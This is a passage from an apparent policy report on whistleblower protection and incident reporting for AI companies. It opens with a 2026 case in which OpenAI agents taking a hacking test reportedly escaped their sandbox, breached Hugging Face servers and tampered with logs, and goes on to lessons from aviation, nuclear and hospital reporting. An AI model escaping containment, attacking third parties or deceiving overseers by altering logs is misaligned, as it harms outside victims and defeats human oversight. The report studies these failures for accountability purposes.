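The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were taking ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI did not design the test to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading, because it excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior". On KQED's reading, many of the incidents that became public in 2026 would fall outside the law because they happened during tests.

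The last condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the deception did so, because a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties, and most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the harm it could do if it went wrong. The counterargument is that SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe. According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of machines. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

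Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A spokesperson for the Office later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The investigators published their findings on log tampering about two weeks after the hearing, so the public evidence of deception was weaker when Snow spoke than it is now.

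Officials may also have been relying on a simplified summary of the law. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarises the reporting duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves out the deception clause, the only part of the duty that could have applied.

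The statute is probably broad enough that an official who wanted a report could have asked for one. But the company has to interpret the statute first, and it has little reason to choose the broader reading. Arnold and Llerena add that nobody can tell whether an event demonstrates increased risk without investigating it, although a reporting duty is meant to produce that information.

The Next Web points out that the duty to report under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act begins when a company places a model on the market, and that the main model in the breach was an internal research prototype. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released, so a regulator could argue that the duty applied to its part in the attack. OpenAI notified EU authorities anyway. If Article 55 does not cover unreleased models, employees in Europe also have weaker protection, because the EU's whistleblower rules protect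 reports of breaches of the AI Act.

OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state published recommendations for new AI safety legislation, including continuing oversight requirements for developers.

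### What an OpenAI employee could have disclosed

Under the state's interpretation, OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, so an employee could not have relied on a failure to report it. She would have needed another ground, and the table lists the main ones.

| What she discloses | Whom Californian law protects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI failed to report a critical safety incident | Any employee with reasonable cause to believe it | Officials say there was no duty |
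| OpenAI did not follow its published safety framework | Any employee with reasonable cause to believe it | The framework may be ambiguous |
| OpenAI made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework | Any employee with reasonable cause to believe it | The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith |
| OpenAI's testing posed a catastrophic risk | Covered employees with reasonable cause to believe it | The danger must be specific, substantial and very large |
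| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, told directly to Hugging Face | Nobody, under SB 53 or section 1102.5 | The victim is not a listed recipient |

The protection depends on what the employee reasonably believed, so it could cover her even if she was wrong about the law. An employee who knew in late July that agents had tampered with logs could plausibly have thought that the deception clause applied. That belief would be harder to defend after Snow's statement on 10 August, unless she knew something important that the officials did not.

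A breach of the company's own framework is a more promising ground because it does not require an incident. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not, according to Fortune (2026). It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. An employee in such a dispute might show that her reading was reasonable even if a court later preferred the company's. But a company can leave employees less to report by writing a vaguer framework.

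The last row of the table shows a surprising gap in both statutes. Neither lists the victim of an incident among the people an employee may tell. On 14 July, Hugging Face was investigating an attack without knowing who was behind it. If an OpenAI employee had recognised the attackers as OpenAI's agents that day, telling Hugging Face would have been the quickest way to help, but the statutes would not have covered that disclosure. She could have gone to a superior or a government agency, but the statutes would have protected her only if she reported a suspected violation or a catastrophic risk.

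A protected report about OpenAI's failure to notify the state would have added little in this incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after it connected its agents to the breach, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, as KQED reports. A report of what some of its staff knew in May and June would have been much more useful. Whether a reporting duty could have covered that knowledge depends on what counts as discovery.

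### When a company has discovered an incident

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but the law does not define discovery. At a company with thousands of employees, an incident can be recorded in logs and a security team's files, and known to one engineer, before any executive hears of it.

Other laws often treat what employees know as known to their employer. Section 2332 of California's Civil Code treats an employer as having notice of what its agent knows and ought, in good faith and with ordinary care, to pass on. The federal rules on breaches of health records are more explicit, and their deadline runs from the first day on which any member of staff, other than the person who committed the breach, knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. A court might take a similar approach to SB 53, but it could also decide that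 a company discovers a critical safety incident only when someone recognises that the event may qualify as one.

The choice could make a difference of nearly two months. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report and a hypothetical California rule requiring companies to report any escape from a test environment within 15 days.

| Possible date of discovery | What happened | Report due |
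|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet | About 10 June |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents taking ExploitGym | 12 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach | 4 August |

The state would have received a report a month before the breach if the team's observation in May counted as discovery, but three weeks after the breach ended if discovery required OpenAI to understand the connection. A rule that counts only what leaders know would have rewarded OpenAI for its poor internal communication, because the leaders handling the early July incident did not know about the message board.

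Counting every employee's knowledge would also cause problems. A company could miss a deadline because an intern had seen a strange line in a log and thought nothing of it. Lawyers might then advise staff not to write down their suspicions, which would make incidents harder to investigate. A reasonable compromise would be to run the deadline from when someone responsible for safety, security or running the test knows the facts, whether or not that person has worked out their legal significance. The responders of 27 June would almost certainly qualify.

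An employee can remove much of this uncertainty by disclosing internally. If the engineer writes to her manager on 24 March, the company will struggle to claim that it discovered the incident in May. A report through SB 53's internal process is better evidence, because the company has to answer it every month and share it with directors every quarter. The employee's disclosure helps establish when the company's own report was due, and she or a regulator can use that date to show that the company reported late.

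Without such a record, outsiders depend on the company's account. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine when OpenAI learned what it knew or whether it acted appropriately on that knowledge.

### Two agencies with half the information each

In California, companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, while SB 53 directs covered employees to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Tech Policy Press notes that the law does not specify whether it means the state or federal Attorney General, though other parts of the statute give related duties to the state Attorney General.

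This separation makes the reporting duty harder to enforce. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to report, but the Office keeps the record of which reports have arrived. If an employee tells the Attorney General about an injury, the Attorney General has to ask the Office whether the company has reported it. If the company reported on time but left out the most damaging facts, neither agency would notice unless somebody compared the company's report with the employee's account.

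SB 53 allows the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to share reports but does not require it. Before sharing, they must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which LawAI says refers calls to the responsible authority, so some disclosures could reach the Office. LawAI urges the two agencies to work closely together and notes that the Office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

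An employee who relies on section 1102.5 can avoid part of the problem by telling the Office directly that a report is missing, because its staff can check their own records.

A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have put the Attorney General in charge of incident reports. One office would then have seen both incident reports and employee disclosures, but companies might have written more guarded reports to the official who could sue them. Keeping the two separate also protects employees a little, because the Office of Emergency Services deals with developers regularly, and a careless question from its staff could reveal that an employee had made a disclosure.

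From January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce a yearly summary of covered employees' disclosures. Both this summary and the Office's summary of incidents must be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders will not be able to match an employee's disclosure with a company's report.

### Why a company might report

A simple model shows how employees affect a company's decision to report. Suppose a company must report an incident and cares only about cost. Reporting costs R, which includes legal fees, investigations and bad publicity. The company loses D if it conceals the incident and someone exposes it.

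Someone outside the company, such as a victim or a researcher, exposes the incident with chance q. Inside, n employees know about it, and each of them discloses it with chance s. The incident stays secret only if the outsiders miss it and every employee stays silent, so the chance of exposure is

p = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − s)^n.

Concealment has an expected cost of pD, and the company reports if R is smaller than that.

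If q = 0.1, n = 20 and s = 0.02, each employee has only a 2% chance of disclosing the incident, but the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. Multiplying by the 0.9 chance that outsiders miss the incident gives 0.60, so p is about 0.40. If reporting costs $5 million, the company reports only if exposure would cost it more than about $12.5 million. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with different ones.

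| Case | n | s | p | Company reports if D is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 2% | 0.40 | $12.5 million |
| Fewer employees know | 5 | 2% | 0.19 | $27 million |
| Employees are less willing to disclose | 20 | 0.5% | 0.19 | $27 million |
| No employee ever discloses | 20 | 0% | 0.10 | $50 million |

A company can weaken the duty to report by telling fewer employees about an incident, because fewer can then disclose it. If n employees know and each has a small probability s of disclosing, the chance that at least one does so depends mostly on n multiplied by s, the expected number who disclose. Cutting the number of informed employees to a quarter therefore has almost the same effect as cutting each one's probability of disclosing to a quarter. A law that protects employees but lets the company restrict who learns about incidents could lose much of its effect.

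In this model, SB 53's penalty is also too small to matter much by itself. If the maximum fine of $1 million were the only loss, a company facing a 40% chance of exposure would report only if reporting cost less than $400,000. The rest of D has to come from lawsuits, lost customers or reputational damage. Removing the duty to report reduces both D and s, because concealment is no longer a violation and employees have less protection if they reveal it.

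The model rests on several assumptions:

- Employees decide independently of one another.
- Each informed employee is equally likely to disclose.
- The company knows all the values and ignores everything except cost.
- Exposure costs the same whoever causes it and however late it comes.
- Secrecy has no cost of its own.

The assumption that employees decide independently matters most. Colleagues talk to each other, and one dismissal can frighten all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 2% chance that all 20 employees disclose together, and otherwise all stay silent. Then p falls to about 0.12, and the company would report only if D were above about $42 million. Dismissals such as those at OpenAI in October could therefore matter more than the number of people dismissed would suggest, if they affect how the remaining employees behave.

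The last assumption makes secrecy look better than it is, because a company that tells fewer people about an incident has fewer people who can recognise the next one. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that this can be a major drawback.

Nobody has measured s at an AI company, but a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, suggests it is low. Ganz and Koch report that every respondent from a frontier laboratory had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, an employee who expects nothing to happen has little reason to risk her job. Ganz and Koch add that California's Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert, which might raise s more cheaply than stronger legal protection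 would.

### Estimating how many incidents go unreported

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local. A regulator who receives both company reports and employee disclosures could estimate how many incidents are missing from both by checking how much the two overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

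Suppose companies report 40 incidents in a year and employees disclose 10, of which 5 also appear in the company reports. Company reports therefore cover half of the incidents that employees disclosed. If they also cover half of all incidents, there were 80:

40 × 10 ÷ 5 = 80.

The regulator knows about 45 different incidents, so the estimate implies that another 35 appear in neither stream.

The calculation assumes that employees are equally likely to disclose an incident whether or not the company has reported it. In practice, employees may disclose mainly what companies leave out, since they have little reason to risk their jobs over something the regulator already knows. Suppose there were 50 incidents and companies reported 40 of them. Employees disclosed 10, including 8 of the 10 that companies had omitted and 2 of the 40 they had reported. The formula then gives 40 × 10 ÷ 2 = 200,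 four times the true number.

The estimate can also be too low. An incident that crashes a server and is noticed by much of the security team is more likely to appear in both streams than one visible only in a transcript, so the overlap is too large. The two errors could partly cancel out, but a regulator would not know by how much.

Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. With an overlap of 4 instead of 5, the estimate would be 100, and with 6 it would be about 67. The regulator also has to recognise when two reports describe the same incident, which may be difficult if an anonymous employee leaves out the date and the name of the model. Every missed match reduces the overlap and inflates the estimate.

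Boden and Ozonoff applied the method to a similar problem in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2008), comparing injuries that US employers recorded for a government survey with workers' compensation claims. As with company reports and employee disclosures, one source depends on employers and the other usually starts with a worker. But a worker who claims compensation normally has to tell her employer about the injury, which makes the employer more likely to record it. Employees of AI companies may mainly disclose what their company has concealed, so the bias could run in the opposite direction.

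Workplace injuries are also common enough to produce large samples, while California's threshold is so high that both streams may contain few incidents or none. The method would be more useful if companies had to report near misses, and if the Office and the Attorney General agreed on a way to match their records without revealing who had made a disclosure. Even without a reliable total, the five employee disclosures that match no company report would be valuable, because the Attorney General could investigate each one.

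## Aviation and nuclear power: what happened to insiders' warnings

California's reporting duty for AI companies is less than a year old, so it is too early to tell how much insiders' warnings help in the AI industry. Aviation and nuclear power have collected such warnings for decades, and investigators have traced in detail what happened to some of them.

The idea that insiders give early warning combines three claims:

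- Insiders know about a danger before regulators or the public do.
- They report it before it would otherwise come out.
- Their reports lead someone to correct it earlier.

An employee can know about a problem and stay silent, or report it and be ignored. In most of the cases below, somebody knew early and told someone, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it, or they did not act on it.

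These cases are a biased sample, because investigators look for warnings after something has gone wrong. Suppose staff at 1,000 facilities each write to their managers about a hazard that could kill people, and one facility then has an accident. Investigators will find that facility's letter and correctly conclude that staff had warned of the danger. They will not read the other 999 letters, which may have been just as convincing. The cases therefore show how organisations handled warnings that turned out to matter, but not how often warnings are false. Statistics from hospitals and corporate fraud are a better guide to how much insiders detect.

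### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514 was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. The controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were 44 miles out, on a route without clearly defined minimum altitudes. They descended to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only closer to the airport. The aircraft hit a mountain 25 nautical miles northwest of Dulles, killing all 92 people on board, according to *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

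Its investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed at the same place, on the same approach, six weeks earlier. United had recently set up an internal programme that encouraged crews to report safety problems anonymously. The crew reported the ambiguous approach chart, and United warned its other pilots.

The warning never reached TWA's pilots. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, also knew about the near miss, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the information as "shared within company only". If the 1996 account is right, the FAA knew that a published chart could mislead pilots and had no established way to tell other airlines quickly.

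All three claims are true of United but not of the industry as a whole. United's pilots knew about the problem, reported it and got a correction within six weeks. Stronger protection for them would not have helped the rest of the industry, because they had already reported the problem. A duty to report accidents would not have helped either, because United had not had an accident.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

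In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential programme for reporting incidents. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA realised people would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots' licences, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and limits the penalties for people who use it, while NASA receives and analyses the reports.

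According to NASA's briefing, a report goes through five steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker submits a form online or by post. An identification strip at the top carries her name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they can send out a warning.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify details.
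4. NASA removes all identifying information, returns the strip to the reporter as proof that she filed the report, and destroys the original.
5. Selected reports go into a public database, where analysts combine several accounts of one event into a single record.

This procedure makes reports confidential at first and nearly anonymous later. By NASA's own account, the system processed more than 338,000 reports in its first 20 years without violating any reporter's confidentiality. NASA also removes company names (NASA, 2021), so no one can use the public database to hold a particular airline to account.

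The immunity is narrower than people sometimes assume. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies 500 feet too low. The FAA may not use her ASRS report against her, but it may find out from radar. It can then still record a violation. It will not fine her or suspend her licence, however, if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
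- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have.

Reports about accidents and crimes get no protection. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms, as NASA (2017) notes.

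The immunity protects people from the regulator when they report their own mistakes, but it does not stop an airline from firing a mechanic who complains about her manager. ASRS protects her from her employer only by keeping her name secret. If the airline works out who she is, she needs a separate whistleblower law to protect her.

The system received about 400 reports a month at the start and 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, according to NASA (2026). Airline and air taxi pilots filed 53% of the 8,846 reports from February 2026. Mechanics and controllers each filed about 3%, so the system collects much more about what pilots see than about what happens in repair hangars.

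When a report describes a hazard that someone could remove, such as a defective navigation aid or a confusing procedure, NASA sends a de-identified alert to the organisation responsible. It issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports it received that month. Some alerts lead to quick and cheap corrections. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would repaint, enlarge and move a marking that pilots might misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about a holding pattern and arranged a correction.

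ASRS would have given United's warning a way to reach TWA. But NASA does not verify the reports and cannot order anyone to act on an alert, so correcting a reported danger still depends on the airline, airport or regulator that receives the alert.

### Mandatory reports and the airlines' own programmes

ASRS supplements mandatory reporting. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) by agreement with the FAA. A committee of representatives from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and recommends corrections. Airlines can forward ASAP reports to ASRS electronically.

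| System | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident notification | The operator | Accidents and listed serious incidents | NTSB | None |
| ASAP | Employees of a participating company | Safety problems, including their own errors | Committee of company, FAA and usually union | Normally no punishment for unintentional errors the committee accepts |
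| ASRS | Anyone involved in aviation | Incidents and hazards short of an accident | NASA | Confidentiality; no FAA penalty if the reporter meets the conditions |

An ASAP committee knows which crew, aircraft and airport a report concerns, so it is better placed than ASRS to fix a local problem. ASRS can pass a warning from one airline to all the others. United's 1974 programme did roughly what an ASAP does now.

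### Why report counts cannot measure safety

NASA calls the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented "unknowable". The system covered the whole country from the start, so there is no comparable group of flights without it. Other safety measures also arrived at about the same time. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the TWA crash led to calls for devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Such a device might have saved Flight 514 even without a report from United.

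The best evidence that ASRS helps is that others have used its data. NASA says ASRS data contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight, and to the development of collision-avoidance systems. These changes plausibly saved lives, but the FAA might have made them without ASRS, perhaps later.

The number of reports says little about how safe flying is, because it is the product of three quantities:

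reports = flights × incidents per flight × share of incidents that people report.

Suppose the number of flights stays the same, incidents per flight fall by 20%, and the share of incidents that people report rises from 10% to 15%. Reports then rise by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2) even though flying has become safer. In practice all three quantities change at once. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

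When the number of reports recovered to more than 100,000 in 2023, NASA called it a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The Swiss aviation regulator, FOCA, also attributes the growth in its reports since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. Both may be right, but the counts alone cannot confirm it. If an agency takes a rise in reports as a sign of openness and a fall as a sign of safety, it will interpret any change as an improvement.

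The mix of reports is more informative. In ASAP data from business aviation, altitude deviations and aircraft coming too close together have made up about 32% of reports in each of the past three years. ACSF, a safety foundation for charter and business flying, concludes that such data can point to where risk is concentrated but cannot yet measure how much the risk has changed (ACSF, 2026).

### The Washington collision of 2025

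On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The United States already had several systems for reporting close calls, so the accident is a test of whether collecting warnings is enough to prevent a crash.

The helicopter was using a published route that passed under the approach to a runway. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's recommended maximum altitude would have been about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the NTSB's full analysis of how this arrangement had lasted.

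People who worked at the airport knew about the danger before PSA Airlines Flight 5342 collided with a US Army helicopter. The reporting systems contained an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport (Price, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). The reports described several conditions also present in the accident, including complex airspace, communication problems and the difficulty of combining two controllers' positions.

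Automated systems recorded far more close calls. Surveillance data showed that between January 2018 and February 2025, an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of two routes came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. These data were enough to show the FAA that close calls were common. It needed employees to explain why, and they did this quite well in their reports.

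However, staff did not report everything they knew. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports Price's statement that employees feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". The Army's system contained no near misses or hazard reports from the area, although Army helicopters had been involved in close calls there.

The biggest failure was in correcting the problem:

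- A working group on helicopter traffic proposed changes to the route, but the FAA did not adopt them.
- In 2023 the regional control centre asked for fewer arrivals per hour. Its manager told investigators that the request went no further up because it was "too political".
- A contractor who checked the tower's compliance with FAA rules told its manager that he was worried about conflicts with the helicopter routes.
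- The FAA mostly reviewed close calls one at a time to see whether someone had broken a rule, and missed the pattern.

The NTSB included the FAA's failure to act on recommendations in the probable cause. Acting on them would have made traffic harder to manage, because standard separation between helicopters and aeroplanes would probably have meant holding helicopters and sending some aeroplanes around for a second approach, at an airport already short of space.

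After the accident, the FAA immediately restricted helicopter traffic and removed that section of the route from its charts within seven weeks. The agency could therefore make a correction once it considered the disruption worthwhile. Even so, a National Academies review found in November 2026 that hazardous gaps remained, according to Daleo's *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (2026). AIN's *Task Group* (2026) mentions an unresolved conflict over the altitude requirements for routes.

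The accident also shows how false alarms can weaken people's responses to warnings. An automatic alert warned the controller about the two aircraft, and he responded about six seconds later. The same kind of alert had been audible during 18 of the tower's transmissions in the preceding half hour. The NTSB cites research estimating that 81–87% of these alerts are a nuisance and suggesting that so many of them may blunt controllers' responses to critical ones. Staff reports may be much more accurate than automatic alerts, but a manager who receives hundreds of them has the same difficulty responding to the critical ones, and investigators who start from the accident see only the warning that was right.

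### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

Some Boeing employees had come close to identifying the flaw. A House committee reported in September 2020 that an engineer had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, although one of its test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012.

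In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 told a colleague in a private message that MCAS was running out of control in the simulator and that he had unknowingly misled regulators. The FAA did not see the message until October 2019. The pilot's lawyers argued that the simulator was faulty, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. He may have known about a serious problem and not reported it, or he may have seen only a simulator fault.

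In the best-known internal warning, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the head of the programme in June 2018 to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Between the two 737 MAX crashes, Pierson also wrote to the chief executive and the board. Ethiopian investigators later linked the faulty sensor on the second plane to production defects, but the NTSB thought it more likely that a bird had hit it. Pierson's warning is therefore good evidence that Boeing did not act on a serious concern, but much weaker evidence that an insider had foreseen the crashes.

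Fear may have kept employees from raising other concerns. Boeing employs engineers who approve parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of the engineers who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA also had a clear warning between the two crashes. In December 2018 its internal analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

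Congress then ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA's expert panel published its findings in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the staff. Boeing had several reporting channels, including a portal called Speak Up, and employees were unsure which to use and when. They preferred to report to their own managers. Some doubted that Speak Up would keep them anonymous. The managers who set an employee's pay could also investigate her concern.

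Five years after the second crash, Boeing employees had several places to report a concern but still had reasons not to use them. The company had reorganised the supervision of the engineers who work on the FAA's behalf. The panel thought this made interference less likely but still left room for retaliation through salaries and the ranking of staff for layoffs.

### Reporting in nuclear power

US nuclear plants must report events much less serious than those AI companies must report. A plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of specified categories of events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the category, and normally has 60 days to send a written report. That report must give the cause, the corrective action and any similar past events at the plant. The NRC publishes most of these reports.

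Employees can take a concern to their company, to the NRC inspectors who work at the plant, or to the agency's allegation programme. The NRC defines an allegation as an unverified claim of impropriety or inadequacy in a regulated activity. A board of NRC staff decides how to respond, and the agency can inspect the plant, open an investigation or ask the company to look into the matter and reply. The agency then writes to the person who raised the concern with its findings.

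Asking the company to assess an allegation saves inspectors' time, but it can expose the employee, and the company may be assessing its own managers. NRC policy therefore rules this out when it could reveal who made the allegation.

The programme received several hundred allegations a year for much of the 2010s. The NRC publishes how many it has received about each plant and how many it has substantiated. These figures help answer the question that accident investigations leave open, because they include warnings that no accident followed. They still need to be read with care, because an unsubstantiated allegation may be true but too vague to check, and a substantiated one may concern a minor breach of paperwork rules.

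Federal rules forbid nuclear plants and their contractors from punishing workers who raise safety concerns with their employer or the NRC. The NRC can fine a company that retaliates but cannot reinstate the worker, who must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days to seek her job back. Unlike SB 53, these rules cover contractors' staff and do not require a worker to show that the danger is catastrophic.

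### Millstone

In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, noticed that the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut was moving all of its fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, although the safety analysis assumed that it would normally move about a third. The plant also began moving fuel about 65 hours after shutdown instead of waiting 250 hours, according to TIME's cover story of March 1996. Fuel gives off a great deal of heat just after a shutdown, so moving too much of it too soon could have overwhelmed the pool's cooling system.

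TIME reported that the company denied the problem for 18 months. Galatis then went to the NRC and learned that its staff had known about the practice for years without stopping it. In August 1995 he filed a formal petition with the help of an outside group. Millstone 1 shut down for refuelling that November and never restarted. The two other reactors at the site closed in early 1996 as inspectors found wider problems, and they stayed shut for more than two years.

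Galatis had found a real violation and reported it, but getting a full response took more than three years, a public petition and coverage in a national magazine. The law already protected him, and the regulator already had the information but was unwilling to treat a familiar practice as a violation. No accident happened at Millstone, so the case does not show how likely the practice was to cause one.

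As well as addressing the fuel pool, the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities in October 1996 to have an independent group oversee how the company handled employees' concerns. The company had to make progress on this before it could restart the reactors, which gave managers a strong financial reason to listen to their staff. In 1999 the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including false statements to the NRC, and agreed to pay $10 million.

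### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, where leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water.

Staff had seen the signs for years. Photographs from April 2000 show rust-coloured deposits running down from openings above the lid. By 2001, air filters in the reactor building that had previously lasted for weeks were clogging with rust every day or two. In 1990 engineers had proposed larger openings so that workers could inspect and clean the lid properly, but managers kept postponing the work.

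An internal report at Davis-Besse described the deposits in 2000. NRC inspectors at the plant had access to the report but did not follow it up, and nobody is known to have realised that the lid itself was corroding. The staff had recorded an accurate observation without recognising how serious it was, as had the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in May 2026. The claim that insiders know earlier is therefore only partly true at Davis-Besse.

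The NRC could have found the damage sooner. In autumn 2001, after other plants found cracks in similar parts, its staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, argued for more time, and the agency let the reactor run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced this decision. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about past inspections, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

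One of the engineers whom prosecutors charged had been responsible for cleaning the lid in 2000. He said he was a whistleblower who had asked for more time to finish the job, but a jury convicted him in 2008 of helping to conceal the lid's condition from the NRC. An employee who knows about a danger early may also share responsibility for it, and protection from retaliation does not remove that reason to keep quiet.

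Nuclear plants have to report serious damage once they discover it. At Davis-Besse, this duty did not help until it was nearly too late, because for years nobody had cleared away the deposits to look at the steel underneath.

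## Hospitals and corporate fraud: how much insiders catch, and how early

To measure how many dangers employees fail to notice or never mention, researchers need a list of dangers that doesn't depend on employees' reports. Hospitals come closest, because a patient's medical record often contains signs of harm whether or not a nurse filed a report. Researchers who compared records with reports found that reporting systems captured 14% of the harm in one national sample and 1% in three large hospitals.

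Nobody has a comparable list for corporate fraud, and most of the evidence comes from detected cases. Tips uncover more of those cases than any other method, and more than half of the tips come from employees. The evidence that hotlines lead to earlier detection is weaker than it first appears.

### How much harm hospital staff report

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), compared hospitals' incident reports with patients' medical records. It used a national random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and physicians then identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. HHS OIG asked the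 hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14%.

All 189 hospitals that answered had a reporting system. Staff were no better at reporting the most serious harm than harm overall, and reported only 2 of the 18 events that caused permanent disability or death. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

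The 14% may be somewhat too low, because HHS OIG requested the incident reports about two years after the events, and some hospitals may have lost them or worried about liability if they released them. Harm also includes side effects of correct treatment, so missing 86% of harm doesn't mean missing 86% of mistakes. In a later sample, HHS OIG judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm.

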